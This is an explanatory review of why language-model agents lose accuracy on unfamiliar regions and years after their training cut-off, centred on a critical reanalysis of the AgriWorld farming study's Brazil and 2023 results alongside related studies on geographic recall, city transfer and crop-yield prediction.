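# Why language-model agents lose accuracy in unfamiliar regions and later years

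## When is a region or a year new to a language-model agent?

A language model produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can call a weather service or run code and read the result before it answers. These agents often do worse on places and years unlike those in their training data. Researchers usually offer two explanations. The model may apply one region's patterns to another, for instance by putting the soybean harvest in October everywhere, or it may describe an average year instead of an unusual one. The usual remedy is to let the agent look up current data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made all of these claims about farming in *AgriWorld*, after testing agents on fields in Brazil and on the year 2023. Farming makes the problem easy to see because the same crop follows different calendars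 on either side of the equator and the weather varies from one season to the next.

Whether the claims hold depends on what counts as new. Brazil appears many times in the training text of any large language model, so we need to explain in what sense it could still be unfamiliar to the model.

### What the model has and what the tools add

Developers build a language model in stages, which *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes for agents that work on city problems. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large and varied collection, and this teaches it a good deal about the world. Later stages adjust the model with much smaller, selected sets of examples. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind, often for one subject. For example, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3, a family of models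 from the Chinese company Alibaba, on farming tasks. They used LoRA, a method that needs relatively little computation because it leaves the original weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. A text-only model has no other source of knowledge. This knowledge ends at the training cut-off, the date of the latest text the model was trained on.

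An agent can obtain information that its weights don't contain. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The agent starts from a state, which is the question and any information supplied with it. It chooses an action, such as requesting satellite images of a field. The tool returns an observation, the agent adds this to its state, and the loop repeats until the agent answers. If answering is the only action available and the loop runs once, the agent is a text-only model, so the difference between the two is one of degree. Some cases fall in between. A one-shot agent writes and runs its code once, without correcting mistakes, while a reflective agent reads the errors and results and revises the code over several turns.

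The tools may return live data, meaning measurements or documents fetched when someone asks the question, or archived data, meaning the same kinds of records for a past date. A test on 2023 run in 2026 must use archived data, even if the researchers write of "real-time sensor streams", as in the farming study. Archives can contain hindsight because statistical agencies revise their figures, so the number on file today may differ from the one a farmer or trader could have seen at the time. To avoid this, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a monthly test of financial knowledge, builds its questions about American economic indicators from the versions of the data available in the month concerned.

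A model can also have learned the outcome from its pretraining text. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage and distinguish it from feature leakage, where the inputs contain information from after the moment of decision. Researchers can prevent feature leakage by filtering the input records by date, but they cannot filter a trained model this way. An agent that appears to estimate the 2023 harvest from archived satellite images may be partly relying on pretraining text that reported it.

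### Left out, too late, or rare

A place or a year can be new to a model because it is missing from the fine-tuning data, falls after the training cut-off, or rarely appears in the training text.

Leaving a region or year out of the fine-tuning data is the easiest way to make it new to a model, since researchers control that data completely. Zhang and colleagues did this with Brazil. This is also the mildest kind of newness, because the model has not practiced farming tasks set in Brazil but keeps whatever it learned about Brazilian soybeans in pretraining.

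A year after the cut-off is new in a much stronger sense, because a text-only model can only extrapolate. The cut-off itself is hard to find. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about dated news events, graded each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for the dates at which the average score fell sharply. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the drop came in September 2023, although the company gives a cut-off of July 2024. Li and colleagues found the opposite error in GPT-6 Astra, whose official cut-off is the end of April 2026 but whose financial knowledge reached its lower level only in June. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as the strict upper bound on the cut-off, since the weights rarely change after release.

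Rarity is a matter of degree, for places as well as years. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than fifty. Model size and the amount written on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy among the 16 models in the main analysis. The same pattern holds for geography. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) reports that the more pretraining documents mentioned a culture, the more of its foods a model had memorised, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For clothing, only 45 of 110 cultures had any memorised items.

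A model can store a rare fact and still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models could complete a fact inside the Wikipedia passage it came from, and then whether they could answer ordinary questions about it. Judged by the completion test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without intermediate reasoning. The gap between popular and obscure facts was a few percentage points in storage but often more than 25 in recall. Even obscure facts in Wikipedia are fairly well documented, so the storage rate may be lower for facts such as the planting dates in a single Brazilian municipality.

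A year can be new in one of these senses but not in the others. Pęzik and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model whose weights anyone can download. They found a single break in its knowledge of the news, in July 2024, and a high average score of 1.48 out of 2 before that. If someone fine-tuned the model on farm records that stop in 2022, the year 2023 would be new only relative to the fine-tuning data, because it precedes the model's cut-off and the model's coverage of that year's news is good.

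The release year alone does not guarantee this. Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, scored 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. That model may also have thin coverage of 2023, although part of the first drop reflects more frequent refusals to answer. All the questions came from British and American news outlets, so even a high score is weak evidence of what a model knows about harvests in Brazil.

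The training cut-off of Qwen3-32B, the base model in the farming study, is harder to establish. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026) lists the model as an April 2025 release and notes that Alibaba publishes no cut-offs for its Qwen models. Meta released Llama 4 Scout in the same month with a stated cut-off of August 2024, so Qwen3's training text very probably covers 2023 too. Nobody outside Alibaba can say how much of that text concerns the year's crops.

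### Whether the questions changed or the answers did

Statisticians describe newness as a change in the data between training and test. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs x, written P(x), changes, but the right answer y to any given input, written P(y|x), stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained on photographs from sunny days and then used in snow. The snow makes the pictures unfamiliar but doesn't change what counts as a car. In a concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input has a different right answer.

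Now consider the question "When are soybeans harvested?" In Iowa a good answer is October. In Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soybean state, it is more like February. Suppose that nine in ten of the training examples containing this question come from Iowa and the rest from Mato Grosso. The chance that "October" is right is an average over places:

P(October | question) = P(October | question, Iowa) × P(Iowa | question) + P(October | question, Mato Grosso) × P(Mato Grosso | question) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

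The same expression gives 0 on a test set drawn wholly from Mato Grosso. This is a severe concept shift, although no farmer has changed the harvest date. Only the share of questions from each place has changed, and the wording of a question doesn't show which place it is about. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that when a hidden variable influences both the input and the answer, a change in how often its values occur can alter P(y|x) even though every underlying mechanism stays the same.

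The concept shift disappears when the question states the place and the date. "When are soybeans harvested in Mato Grosso in 2023?" has the same right answer in any data set. The only difference is that such questions are more common in the test than in training, which is a covariate shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the converse point that a covariate shift can stop being one when parts of the input are dropped. So whether a shift is called a concept shift or a covariate shift depends partly on how much the researcher wrote into the prompt.

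The conversion has a limit when test inputs lie wholly outside the range of the training inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training data do not determine P(y|x) there, so the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. If no training example came from Brazil, the words "Mato Grosso" make the question unambiguous but do not supply the answer, which the model has to get from something else, perhaps a general rule about hemispheres. A date helps even less, because a model cannot tell from "2023" whether it rained. It could tell from a rainfall record. The statistical case for giving an agent tools is that each useful observation adds a missing part of the input.

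For large pretrained models, outsiders also rarely know P(x), the distribution of the training inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple children's stories and then adding typing errors, which the training text should not contain. Nobody can run an equivalent test of whether Brazil is new to a commercial model. A claim that a region is "out of distribution", the field's phrase for inputs unlike the training data, therefore usually refers to the fine-tuning data, whether or not this is stated.

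Agents can also face a change of interface, which is distinct from either shift. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated farm-management tasks, defines the interface as what the agent observes, which actions it may take and what goal it pursues. Weather, crops and prices can all vary while the interface stays fixed. One test changes the interface by removing four of the fifteen fields the agent observes, and another by cutting its available actions from seventeen to five. A move to Brazil could easily bring both kinds of change, with unfamiliar weather and a local weather service that reports different variables. A fall in accuracy alone would not show which change caused it.

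### Measuring the loss

Write A for accuracy on familiar test data and B for accuracy on the new region or year, both in percent. Then

absolute drop = A − B, in percentage points

relative drop = (A − B) / A, usually given as a percentage

An agent whose score falls from 80 to 60 and one whose score falls from 40 to 20 both lose 20 points, but the relative drops are 25% and 50%. Both measures are valid, but they can rank agents differently. A weak agent also has few points to lose, so either figure should be reported with the starting score.

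The score from guessing also matters when interpreting a drop in accuracy. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right on average. An agent whose accuracy falls from A = 40% to B = 25% has a relative drop of 37.5%, but it has lost its entire advantage over guessing. If G is the guessing score, the share of real skill lost is (A − B) / (A − G), which here is 15/15, or 100%.

Correcting for guessing makes a large difference. Li and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 37.0% of their four-option questions correctly for January 2025 and 27.2% for February, the month in which its knowledge reached the lower level. That is a relative drop of 26%. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, its score fell from 12.0 points to 2.2, a drop of about 82%. With 200 questions a month, the remaining 2.2 points are hard to distinguish from luck.

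When a question isn't multiple choice, an agent should be compared with the best answer that requires no knowledge of the case. A program that always answered "October" would do very well at predicting the month of soybean harvests in Iowa but get almost nothing right in Mato Grosso, so G must be calculated separately for each test set. For farm management, Gui and colleagues use an agent that never irrigates or fertilises as the baseline, so a lower score means that an agent did worse than doing nothing.

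Accuracy may also drop because the new questions are harder, so a comparison needs a control for difficulty. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older models whose training ended too early to cover the facts. The older models' accuracy stayed generally close to 25% throughout, and all five newer models in the comparison declined by more than the older ones did.

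## What did the AgriWorld test in Brazil and in 2023 show?

Zhang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in China wanted a language model to work out answers about farming from data instead of recalling them. One example question is which fields are likely to run short of water next week and how to adjust the irrigation. To answer it, an agent has to find the fields on a map, match them to satellite images, soil maps and weather records, and then run a crop model. The team built an environment for this work called AgriWorld, an agent called Agro-Reflective, and a set of test tasks called AgroBench, which is unrelated to the image-recognition test in *AgroBench* (2025). The comparison with Brazil and 2023 is a short final part of their evaluation, with nine accuracy figures and two paragraphs of explanation.

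### The environment and its tasks

AgriWorld is a set of Python functions that an agent can call from the programs it writes. The functions cover five kinds of data: field boundaries, satellite images over time, maps of soil and terrain, weather records, and logs of farmers' actions, such as irrigation. An agent can use them to select fields by region and crop, average a satellite measurement over a field, add up rainfall, simulate crop growth, or predict yield and disease.

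Much of the engineering deals with mismatched data. Satellite images and field boundaries often use different map projections, and some records are daily while others are monthly. AgriWorld converts everything to a common projection and time step, and each function returns its result with its units and resolution. If clouds hide too much of a field, the averaging function stops with an error, because an average over the few visible pixels could be misleading.

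Each task consists of a question, the fields and dates it concerns, the required answer format, and a program that checks the answer. Because the fields and dates are specified, a tool-using agent doesn't have to guess which place and time a question like "When are soybeans harvested?" refers to. The checking program examines the format and units. For numerical questions, it also tests whether the answer is close to a reference program's output. For "what if" questions, it runs the crop simulator to test whether the proposed change has a large enough effect.

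The correct answer in AgroBench is thus often a simulator's output, which may differ from what happened in the field. If the reference program is the same for every region, an agent that writes it correctly will also get the Brazilian questions right, however little it knows about Brazilian farming.

### Three ways of answering

Zhang and colleagues compared a text-only model with a one-shot agent and a reflective agent, both of which had the full set of tools. The reflective agent works in a loop that the team calls execute-observe-refine:

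1. The agent writes a program.
2. AgriWorld runs it and returns the results and any error messages.
3. The checking program examines the output and lists what is wrong with it.
4. The agent identifies the type of fault, such as a unit error or a misaligned map, and writes a correction.

The loop ends when the output passes the check or after 20 turns. On average the agent needed 3.5.

The team fine-tuned the 8- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3. They excluded Brazil from the fine-tuning data and call 2023 an unseen year, but they don't describe how they kept 2023 out, where the 2023 fields were, or which years the Brazilian data came from.

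On ordinary tasks, the results by type were as follows.

| Task | Measure | Text-only | One-shot | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact about a field | Accuracy | 41.2% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Forecasting | Normalised error (lower is better) | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Finding stressed areas | Overlap with the true area, from 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| "What if" questions | Success rate | 14.5% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

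Tools account for most of the improvement on lookups, which need only one function call. On multi-step tasks, the reflective agent also does much better than the one-shot agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, the one-shot agent often fails at forecasting because it combines monthly rainfall with daily temperatures, a mistake the reflective agent can detect and fix.

### Accuracy in Brazil and in 2023

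The shift test gives a single accuracy figure for each condition. The table below lists the published scores and the recomputed drops, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Condition | Familiar data | Brazil | Drop in Brazil | 2023 | Drop in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 41.2% | 18.5% | 22.7 points (55.1%) | 22.1% | 19.1 points (46.4%) |
| One-shot | 48.2% | 26.4% | 21.8 points (45.2%) | 35.8% | 12.4 points (25.7%) |
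| Reflective | 73.8% | 64.5% | 9.3 points (12.6%) | 69.2% | 4.6 points (6.2%) |

The recomputed percentages match the published ones, except for the reflective agent's loss in Brazil, which was published as 12% but rounds to 13%. All three conditions lost more accuracy in Brazil than in 2023.

Zhang and colleagues write that the text-only model did badly in Brazil "likely because" it had overfitted to American crop calendars and assumed, for example, an October harvest. They say it did badly in 2023 because it relied on historical averages and so missed the unusual yield losses of an El Niño year. (El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world.) The reflective agent held up, they say, because it queried local weather stations and satellite data instead of guessing.

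The team didn't test any of these guesses separately, though they are reasonable, and later sections examine how calendar errors arise and why models fall back on averages. The team could have counted how many of the wrong answers about Brazil would have been right for the United States, or checked whether the wrong yield estimates for 2023 clustered around the long-run average. They report no breakdown of the errors in either test, so the table shows that accuracy fell but not why.

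### The one-shot agent had the same tools

The one-shot agent's result in Brazil counts against the third explanation. The agent could query the same weather stations and satellite images as the reflective agent, yet it lost 45% of its accuracy there. Its drop of 21.8 points was almost as large as the text-only model's drop of 22.7. Access to data therefore can't by itself explain why the reflective agent lost so little.

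The tools added only slightly more in Brazil than on familiar data, but much more in 2023. The one-shot agent scored 7.0 points above the text-only model on familiar data, 7.9 points above it in Brazil, and 13.7 points above it in 2023. If access to local data made up for not knowing a region, the advantage should have grown more in Brazil, where the text-only model knew less. These results therefore support data access more strongly for an unusual year than for a new region.

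Unlike the one-shot agent, the reflective agent can revise its program, and the simplest benefit of this is fixing bugs. Zhang and colleagues found bugs, such as syntax errors and wrong column names, in 35% of first programs. The reflective agent recovered from 92% of these.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that a program with a bug always gives a wrong answer and that a working program gives the right answer with probability p. Then

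one-shot accuracy = 0.65 × p = 48.2%, so p = 74.2%

share of programs that work after repair = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.92 = 97.2%

reflective accuracy = 0.972 × 74.2% = 72.1%

The actual figure was 73.8%, so fixing bugs could account for nearly the whole difference between the two agents on familiar data. Similarly, the AgriWorld paper attributes the rise in accuracy from 48.2% with one turn of the loop to 68.5% with four to simple fixes of syntax and mismatched parameters.

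If first programs had more bugs in Brazil and nothing else changed, the share with bugs would have to rise from 35% to 64% to bring the one-shot agent down to 26.4%. The reflective agent would still repair 92% of them and score 70.3%, compared with its actual 64.5%. For 2023, the share would have to be 52%, and the reflective agent would score 71.1%, compared with its actual 69.2%. More bugs could therefore cause a large loss for the one-shot agent and a small one for the reflective agent, even if both knew Brazil and used its data equally well. The remaining gap of about six points in Brazil would need another cause, perhaps programs that ran without errors but used data from the wrong months.

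Zhang and colleagues give no bug rates for Brazil or for 2023, so we can only speculate about why Brazil would produce more bugs. One possible reason is that soybeans in Mato Grosso grow during the rainy season, when clouds could trigger the error for poorly visible fields more often. A one-shot agent would have to stop at that error, while a reflective agent could request images from a longer period.

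On a more favourable reading of the paper's explanation, local data do protect the agent, but only if it can look at them before deciding what to do. A one-shot agent has to write its whole analysis before seeing any data, whereas a reflective agent can look at a field's satellite record, notice that the crop is greenest in January, and then choose the right months for the next step. The shift test can't separate this benefit from that of bug repair, because only the reflective agent could look at data first and repair bugs.

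The team's ablation, an experiment in which they removed parts of the system one at a time, gives some evidence that data matter. The full reflective agent scored 57.6%. Without reflection it scored 50.6%, and without satellite data 41.5%, which is lower than the one-shot agent with all its tools. On these tasks, removing the satellite data lowered accuracy more than twice as much as removing reflection. The reflective agent clearly needs the data, even though having them wasn't enough for the one-shot agent. The team doesn't report the same ablation on the Brazilian fields, which would have shown whether this holds in a new region.

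The ablation is also evidence against the calculation above. If 35% of programs failed and the agent repaired nearly all of them, reflection should have raised the score from 50.6% to about 76%, but it only reached 57.6%. Either many of the bugs did not cause wrong answers, or the bug rates come from different tasks than the scores.

The reflective agent may also have benefited from feedback from the program that marks its answers. In the published algorithm, the loop calls the same checking program that defines a correct answer, and one of the checks compares the agent's number with the reference output. An agent that is told its number is wrong and can try again, up to 20 times, has an easier test than one that answers once. Such feedback would be a form of leakage and would help the agent in any region.

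It is unclear whether it happened. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues write that the loop ends once the output satisfies the format and the physical constraints, which can be checked without the right answer. The reflective agent also got only 73.8% of multiple-choice questions right, when 20 attempts with a verdict on each could have got it nearly all of them. So the full check probably wasn't available on those questions, but it may have been on numerical ones.

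Reflection doesn't always help either. It raised the larger Qwen3 model's multiple-choice score from 67.25% to 73.84% but lowered the smaller model's from 57.55% to 41.34%. The paper doesn't discuss this drop or state which model size was used in Brazil, although the 73.8% suggests it was the larger one.

### Where the starting scores come from

All the percentages in the shift test depend on the scores for familiar data, but those scores appear to come from different tests. The text-only model's 41.2% equals its score on lookup tasks, the one-shot agent's 48.2% equals its overall score in the ablation, and the reflective agent's 73.8% matches its 73.84% on multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues don't explain these matches.

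One of these discrepancies may have a harmless explanation. The experiment that varied the number of turns also starts at 48.2% and ends at about 73.8%, so those two figures may come from the same set of tasks. If so, it's hard to see why the full reflective agent scores 57.6% in the ablation. The text-only figure is even harder to reconcile with the ablation, where that condition scores 21.9%.

To show how much this matters, the table below replaces the starting scores and keeps the scores in Brazil and in 2023 the same. The ablation and the lookup tasks each provide a score for all three conditions.

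| Source of the starting scores | Test | Text-only | One-shot | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift test, as published | Brazil | −55% | −45% | −13% |
| | 2023 | −46% | −26% | −6% |
| Lookup tasks (41.2, 82.5, 86.7) | Brazil | −55% | −68% | −26% |
| | 2023 | −46% | −57% | −20% |
| Ablation (21.9, 48.2, 57.6) | Brazil | −16% | −45% | +12% |
| | 2023 | +1% | −26% | +20% |

If losses are measured from the lookup scores, the one-shot agent loses more than the text-only model, and the reflective agent's losses double or triple. If they are measured from the ablation scores, the text-only model loses little in Brazil and nothing in 2023, and the reflective agent improves in both. Moving to an unfamiliar country is unlikely to improve an agent's accuracy, so the ablation probably used harder tasks than the shift test did. But there is no better reason to trust the published starting scores,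 so the figures of 55%, 45% and 12% can't be used to measure how much a new region reduces accuracy.

Comparing the three systems within Brazil or within 2023 doesn't depend on their starting scores. In Brazil the reflective agent scored 64.5%, the one-shot agent 26.4% and the text-only model 18.5%. If all three answered the same questions, the reflective agent was far better there. This is the most secure result of the test, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent is robust to a change of region.

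It is also unclear which model the text-only condition used. The description of the experiment suggests a fine-tuned Qwen3, but the ablation labels the text-only model "Kimi/GPT", which are commercial models from Moonshot and OpenAI. If the shift test used one of those, the team hadn't fine-tuned it, so leaving Brazil out of the fine-tuning data made no difference to it, and any American bias would have come from its pretraining. If the model was a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, the baseline for its multiple-choice score might be the 67.25% it achieved without reflection, and the fall to 18.5% would be a relative drop of 72%.

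### The origin of the multiple-choice questions

Zhang and colleagues write that they built AgroBench on an existing agricultural benchmark, but they don't name it. The most likely candidate is the benchmark in *AgriEval* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 14,697 multiple-choice questions and 2,167 open ones. Its questions are from Chinese university exams, collected from about 400 documents.

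The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.43% on the multiple-choice questions in both publications, and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 55.33% in both. Two matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The 541 open questions in AgroBench are also almost exactly a quarter of the 2,167, and their four headings (animal, plant, aquatic and herb) resemble four of the six subject areas that Yan and colleagues used.

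Two other scores don't match. GPT-4o scored 50.01% for Yan and colleagues but 36.75% for Zhang and colleagues, and Yi-1.5-34B scored 51.83% and 35.38%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues may have rerun these two models under different conditions and copied the other scores. The examination questions are therefore very probably the source of the multiple-choice part, but this is unconfirmed.

If they are, the reflective agent's starting score and its score in Brazil come from different types of question. *AgriEval* (2025), the longer version of the Chinese work, includes some of the questions. One is about which part of a grouper the lionfish louse lives on (the gills), and another is about which disease is most likely to affect herbs while they dry (gray mold). Neither concerns a particular field or date, and satellite images would not help answer them. A change from 73.8% on such questions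 to 64.5% on fields in Brazil would combine the effects of a new region and a new type of question.

Where the questions came from also matters for the claim about American calendars, because fine-tuning on Chinese examinations would not teach a model that crops ripen in October in Iowa. The comparison of Brazil with California suggests that the team may have added data from American fields, but they don't describe such data in enough detail to tell.

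Zhang and colleagues also don't report what random guessing would score on the Brazilian questions, what format the questions had, or how many tasks of each type they included. Most of the Chinese multiple-choice questions offer seven options, and Yan and colleagues found that random answers were right 17.6% of the time. If the Brazilian questions had the same format, the text-only model's 18.5% would be hardly better than chance. Its fall from 41.2% would then be a loss of 96% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 55% of its total accuracy. If the Brazilian questions asked for numbers, guessing would score close to zero and 18.5% would reflect some knowledge.

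### Sample size and the choice of 2023

The AgriWorld paper reports no sample sizes, repeated runs or error bars for the shift test. This matters most for the reflective agent, whose losses are small. Assuming separate, equally large sets of questions and the usual 95% margin, each set would need about 740 questions to distinguish the agent's drop from 73.8% to 69.2% in 2023 from chance, and about 190 for its drop to 64.5% in Brazil. The larger losses in the other two conditions would need far fewer. The reflective agent's true loss in 2023 could therefore be zero, or two or three times the published figure.

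The ablation gives some idea of how much the results might vary. Two of its rows describe what appears to be the same system, a one-shot agent with all the tools and aligned data, but one gives 48.2% and the other 50.6%. The paper doesn't explain this 2.4-point difference, which is about half the size of the reflective agent's loss in 2023.

The year 2023 is also a weak test of how an agent copes with later years, because Qwen3's training text very probably covers it. A text-only Qwen3 may have read about the losses it failed to predict. Its low score could then come from failing to recall the year or connect it with a particular field, and would be weak evidence about years after the training cut-off.

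The archived data are a weakness in the test of the agents, because Zhang and colleagues don't state whether each task's period ended before the outcome the agent had to predict. If an agent estimating a yield could see images from after the harvest, or weather for the whole season, this would be feature leakage. The 69.2% would then measure how well the agent can reconstruct a bad year from that year's records, which is easier than predicting one.

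## How much accuracy is lost in unfamiliar regions?

The AgriWorld test can't show how much accuracy agents lose in a new region, because its scores for Brazil and for familiar data probably come from different kinds of questions. In other studies, results range from almost no loss to a threefold increase in error. Much of the difference depends on what local information the task requires.

### Recalling facts about a place

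The simplest tests use factual questions about different countries to assess text-only models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose models correctly answer 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia, a relative drop of 85%. The report summarises other researchers' work, and a gap this large may partly reflect the language of the questions, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of place alone.

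*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 English questions whose answers are lists, such as a singer's songs that were nominated for a certain award. The questions came from Wikipedia tables and covered more than 60 countries. Answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's list that is correct with the share of the true list that the model found. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100. Models of every family and size did best on the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia.

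Most models scored higher on South America than on any other region outside the United States, which is surprising because far more English text concerns Europe. Brazil is therefore on a continent where these models are relatively accurate, at least about films, sport or politics. The result may not be robust, because 78% of the questions concern North America and only a few concern South America. The question writers also chose popular topics with a Wikipedia table, so the South American subjects may be unusually famous. Finally, the scores for each continent don't adjust for topic, although models scored much higher on travel than on lifestyle.

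Most of the errors in ListQA were failures of recall. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine of the models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, their scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6's score, for example, went from 34.6 to 84.7. The published gains aren't split by continent, so we don't know whether the page also closed the gap between regions.

### A task on which Africa came first

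The ranking of continents can reverse when the task changes. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) gave eight models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another, sometimes after several hours had passed. The test covered 289 places in 217 countries. The best model, Llama3-70B, was almost perfect at adding hours within a single city. It correctly converted the time to another city in 56.1% of cases, but in only 33.4% when it also had to add hours.

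Llama3-70B did best when the second city was in Africa. It also did well for cities in South America and around Russia, but clearly worse for those in North America, Oceania and Greenland. Holtermann and colleagues found no clear pattern by continent, income or population across the models, although they had expected a bias towards Western countries.

This task requires only each city's offset from universal time on the given date. These offsets are well documented even for small countries, and Llama3-70B gave the right time zone for 90% of the places when asked directly. Seasonal clock changes make the task harder. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, about a quarter came from mishandling daylight saving time, and nearly half used the wrong offset for at least one city. Most of the United States and Canada change their clocks seasonally, while most of Africa, most of South America and all of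 Russia keep the same time all year. This difference probably explains part of the ranking, although the study didn't test it.

Familiarity still mattered, but more for individual cities than for continents. The team estimated it from the perplexity of a sentence naming the city, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Accuracy was 53.9% when both city names were fairly familiar to Llama3-70B and 29.9% when both were among the least familiar. Adding the time zones to the question raised accuracy on the hardest task from 33.4% to 76.3%, which suggests that the model often failed to use facts it could state when asked.

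All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The reversal still shows that distance from the United States doesn't by itself make a region unfamiliar. Difficulty depends on which local facts a task requires, how well people have documented them, and how complicated the local rules are.

### Moving a trained model to another city

Recall tests compare a model's knowledge of different places. Several studies of cities instead show what happens when developers train a model to do a job in one place and then use it in another, which is closer to what AgriWorld tried in Brazil.

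In *From Symbolic to Geometric*, Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B to receive each building, road or landmark as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its shape and position. They replaced place names with index numbers so the model couldn't rely on anything it had read about a street. The model had to estimate areas, lengths and distances and find the nearest of several objects. The team trained one version on Los Angeles and another on Beijing, then tested each in the other city and compared it with the version trained there.

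The Los Angeles version did 46.0% worse than the local one on the area test in Beijing. Its performance was stable on the other tasks, and the smallest loss in the experiment was 0.01%. The area test is scored by average error, so presumably the error was 46% larger. If so, the Los Angeles version did worse than an ordinary Qwen3-8B the team fine-tuned on coordinates written as text. Chu and colleagues attribute the loss to the vectors, because current methods of encoding shapes represent area poorly.

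The study also allows a comparison between geometry and local knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about which of several objects was nearest, sometimes with coordinates and sometimes with only the names of the objects and the city. With coordinates, it got 71.9% of the questions about points and roads right in Beijing and 76.6% in Los Angeles. With names alone, it got 22.7% and 21.9% right, which may be no better than guessing. The model therefore showed no more knowledge of individual streets in Los Angeles than in Beijing.

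Traffic routing also seems to transfer to a new city, although the evidence doesn't show how much accuracy is lost. In *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a system called CityNav in a traffic simulation of New York. One agent chooses the districts a vehicle passes through, and others choose a route through each district from a short list. They then ran CityNav in a simulation of Chicago without retraining it.

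In Chicago, CityNav completed 1,073 trips, 36% more than the 788 completed by the best of six conventional route-finding methods, although the paper's text describes CityNav's total as roughly double. In New York the lead was much larger, at 2,952 trips to 778. The difference between the two leads doesn't show how much accuracy CityNav lost by changing cities, because the two simulations had different roads and very different amounts of traffic. A version trained on Chicago would have been the right baseline, but Zhou and colleagues didn't train one. CityNav's average travel times were longer than those of four of the six methods, but these averages don't measure the loss either. They include only completed trips, and the conventional methods left most vehicles stuck and finished mainly short journeys.

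CityNav needed little stored knowledge of Chicago because the simulation supplied the road network, the candidate routes and the current congestion. Its agents had to apply what they had learned in New York about choosing between routes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AgriWorld, measured the loss in predicting vehicle movements in *A Vision-Based Next GPS Location Prediction Model*. They drew twelve successive positions of a vehicle, 45 seconds apart, on a street map and trained a small model that accepts images and text to predict the thirteenth. For comparison, they trained NextLocLLM, a language model that uses coordinates and nearby places of interest. The table shows both models' average error in the Chinese city of Chengdu, with the increase over local training in brackets.

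| Training city | Map-reading model | NextLocLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chengdu | 253 m | 254 m |
| San Francisco | 309 m (+22%) | 338 m (+33%) |
| Rome | 314 m (+24%) | 352 m (+38%) |
| Porto | 368 m (+45%) | 373 m (+47%) |

Training on a different city still gave much better accuracy than no training. AgentMove, which uses a general language model not trained for this task, had an average error of 590 m in Chengdu.

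The map-reading model had a map of Chengdu's streets, but its accuracy still fell by 22–45%. A map doesn't show how fast traffic moves or which turns drivers prefer, and these probably differ between cities. The map may have helped a little, since this model lost less accuracy than NextLocLLM from every starting city, but the two models also differ in other ways.

The team also tested transfer to Porto, where the map-reading model's error rose by 30–66%. Those results are less reliable because, for several other models in Porto, the published root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible for the same set of predictions.

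### Yield models that never read any text

A study of American harvests shows that models can lose accuracy in a new region even without learning from text that covers some countries too much and others too little. Such text could still contribute to the loss in the models described so far, since they all learned from text at some stage.

Chakravarty (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, tested two neural networks, neither of them a language model, on corn and soybean yields in more than 1,200 US counties. GNN-RNN used weather records and accounted for conditions in neighbouring counties, while MMST-ViT used weather records and satellite images. Chakravarty grouped the counties into seven farming regions defined by the US Department of Agriculture, trained the networks on data from 2017–2021 and tested them on data from 2022.

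When the networks predicted the following year in the region they were trained on, the loss was moderate. When Chakravarty held a whole region out of training, the loss was much larger, and R² was often negative. R² is a standard measure of how well predictions match outcomes:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the actual yields and their mean)

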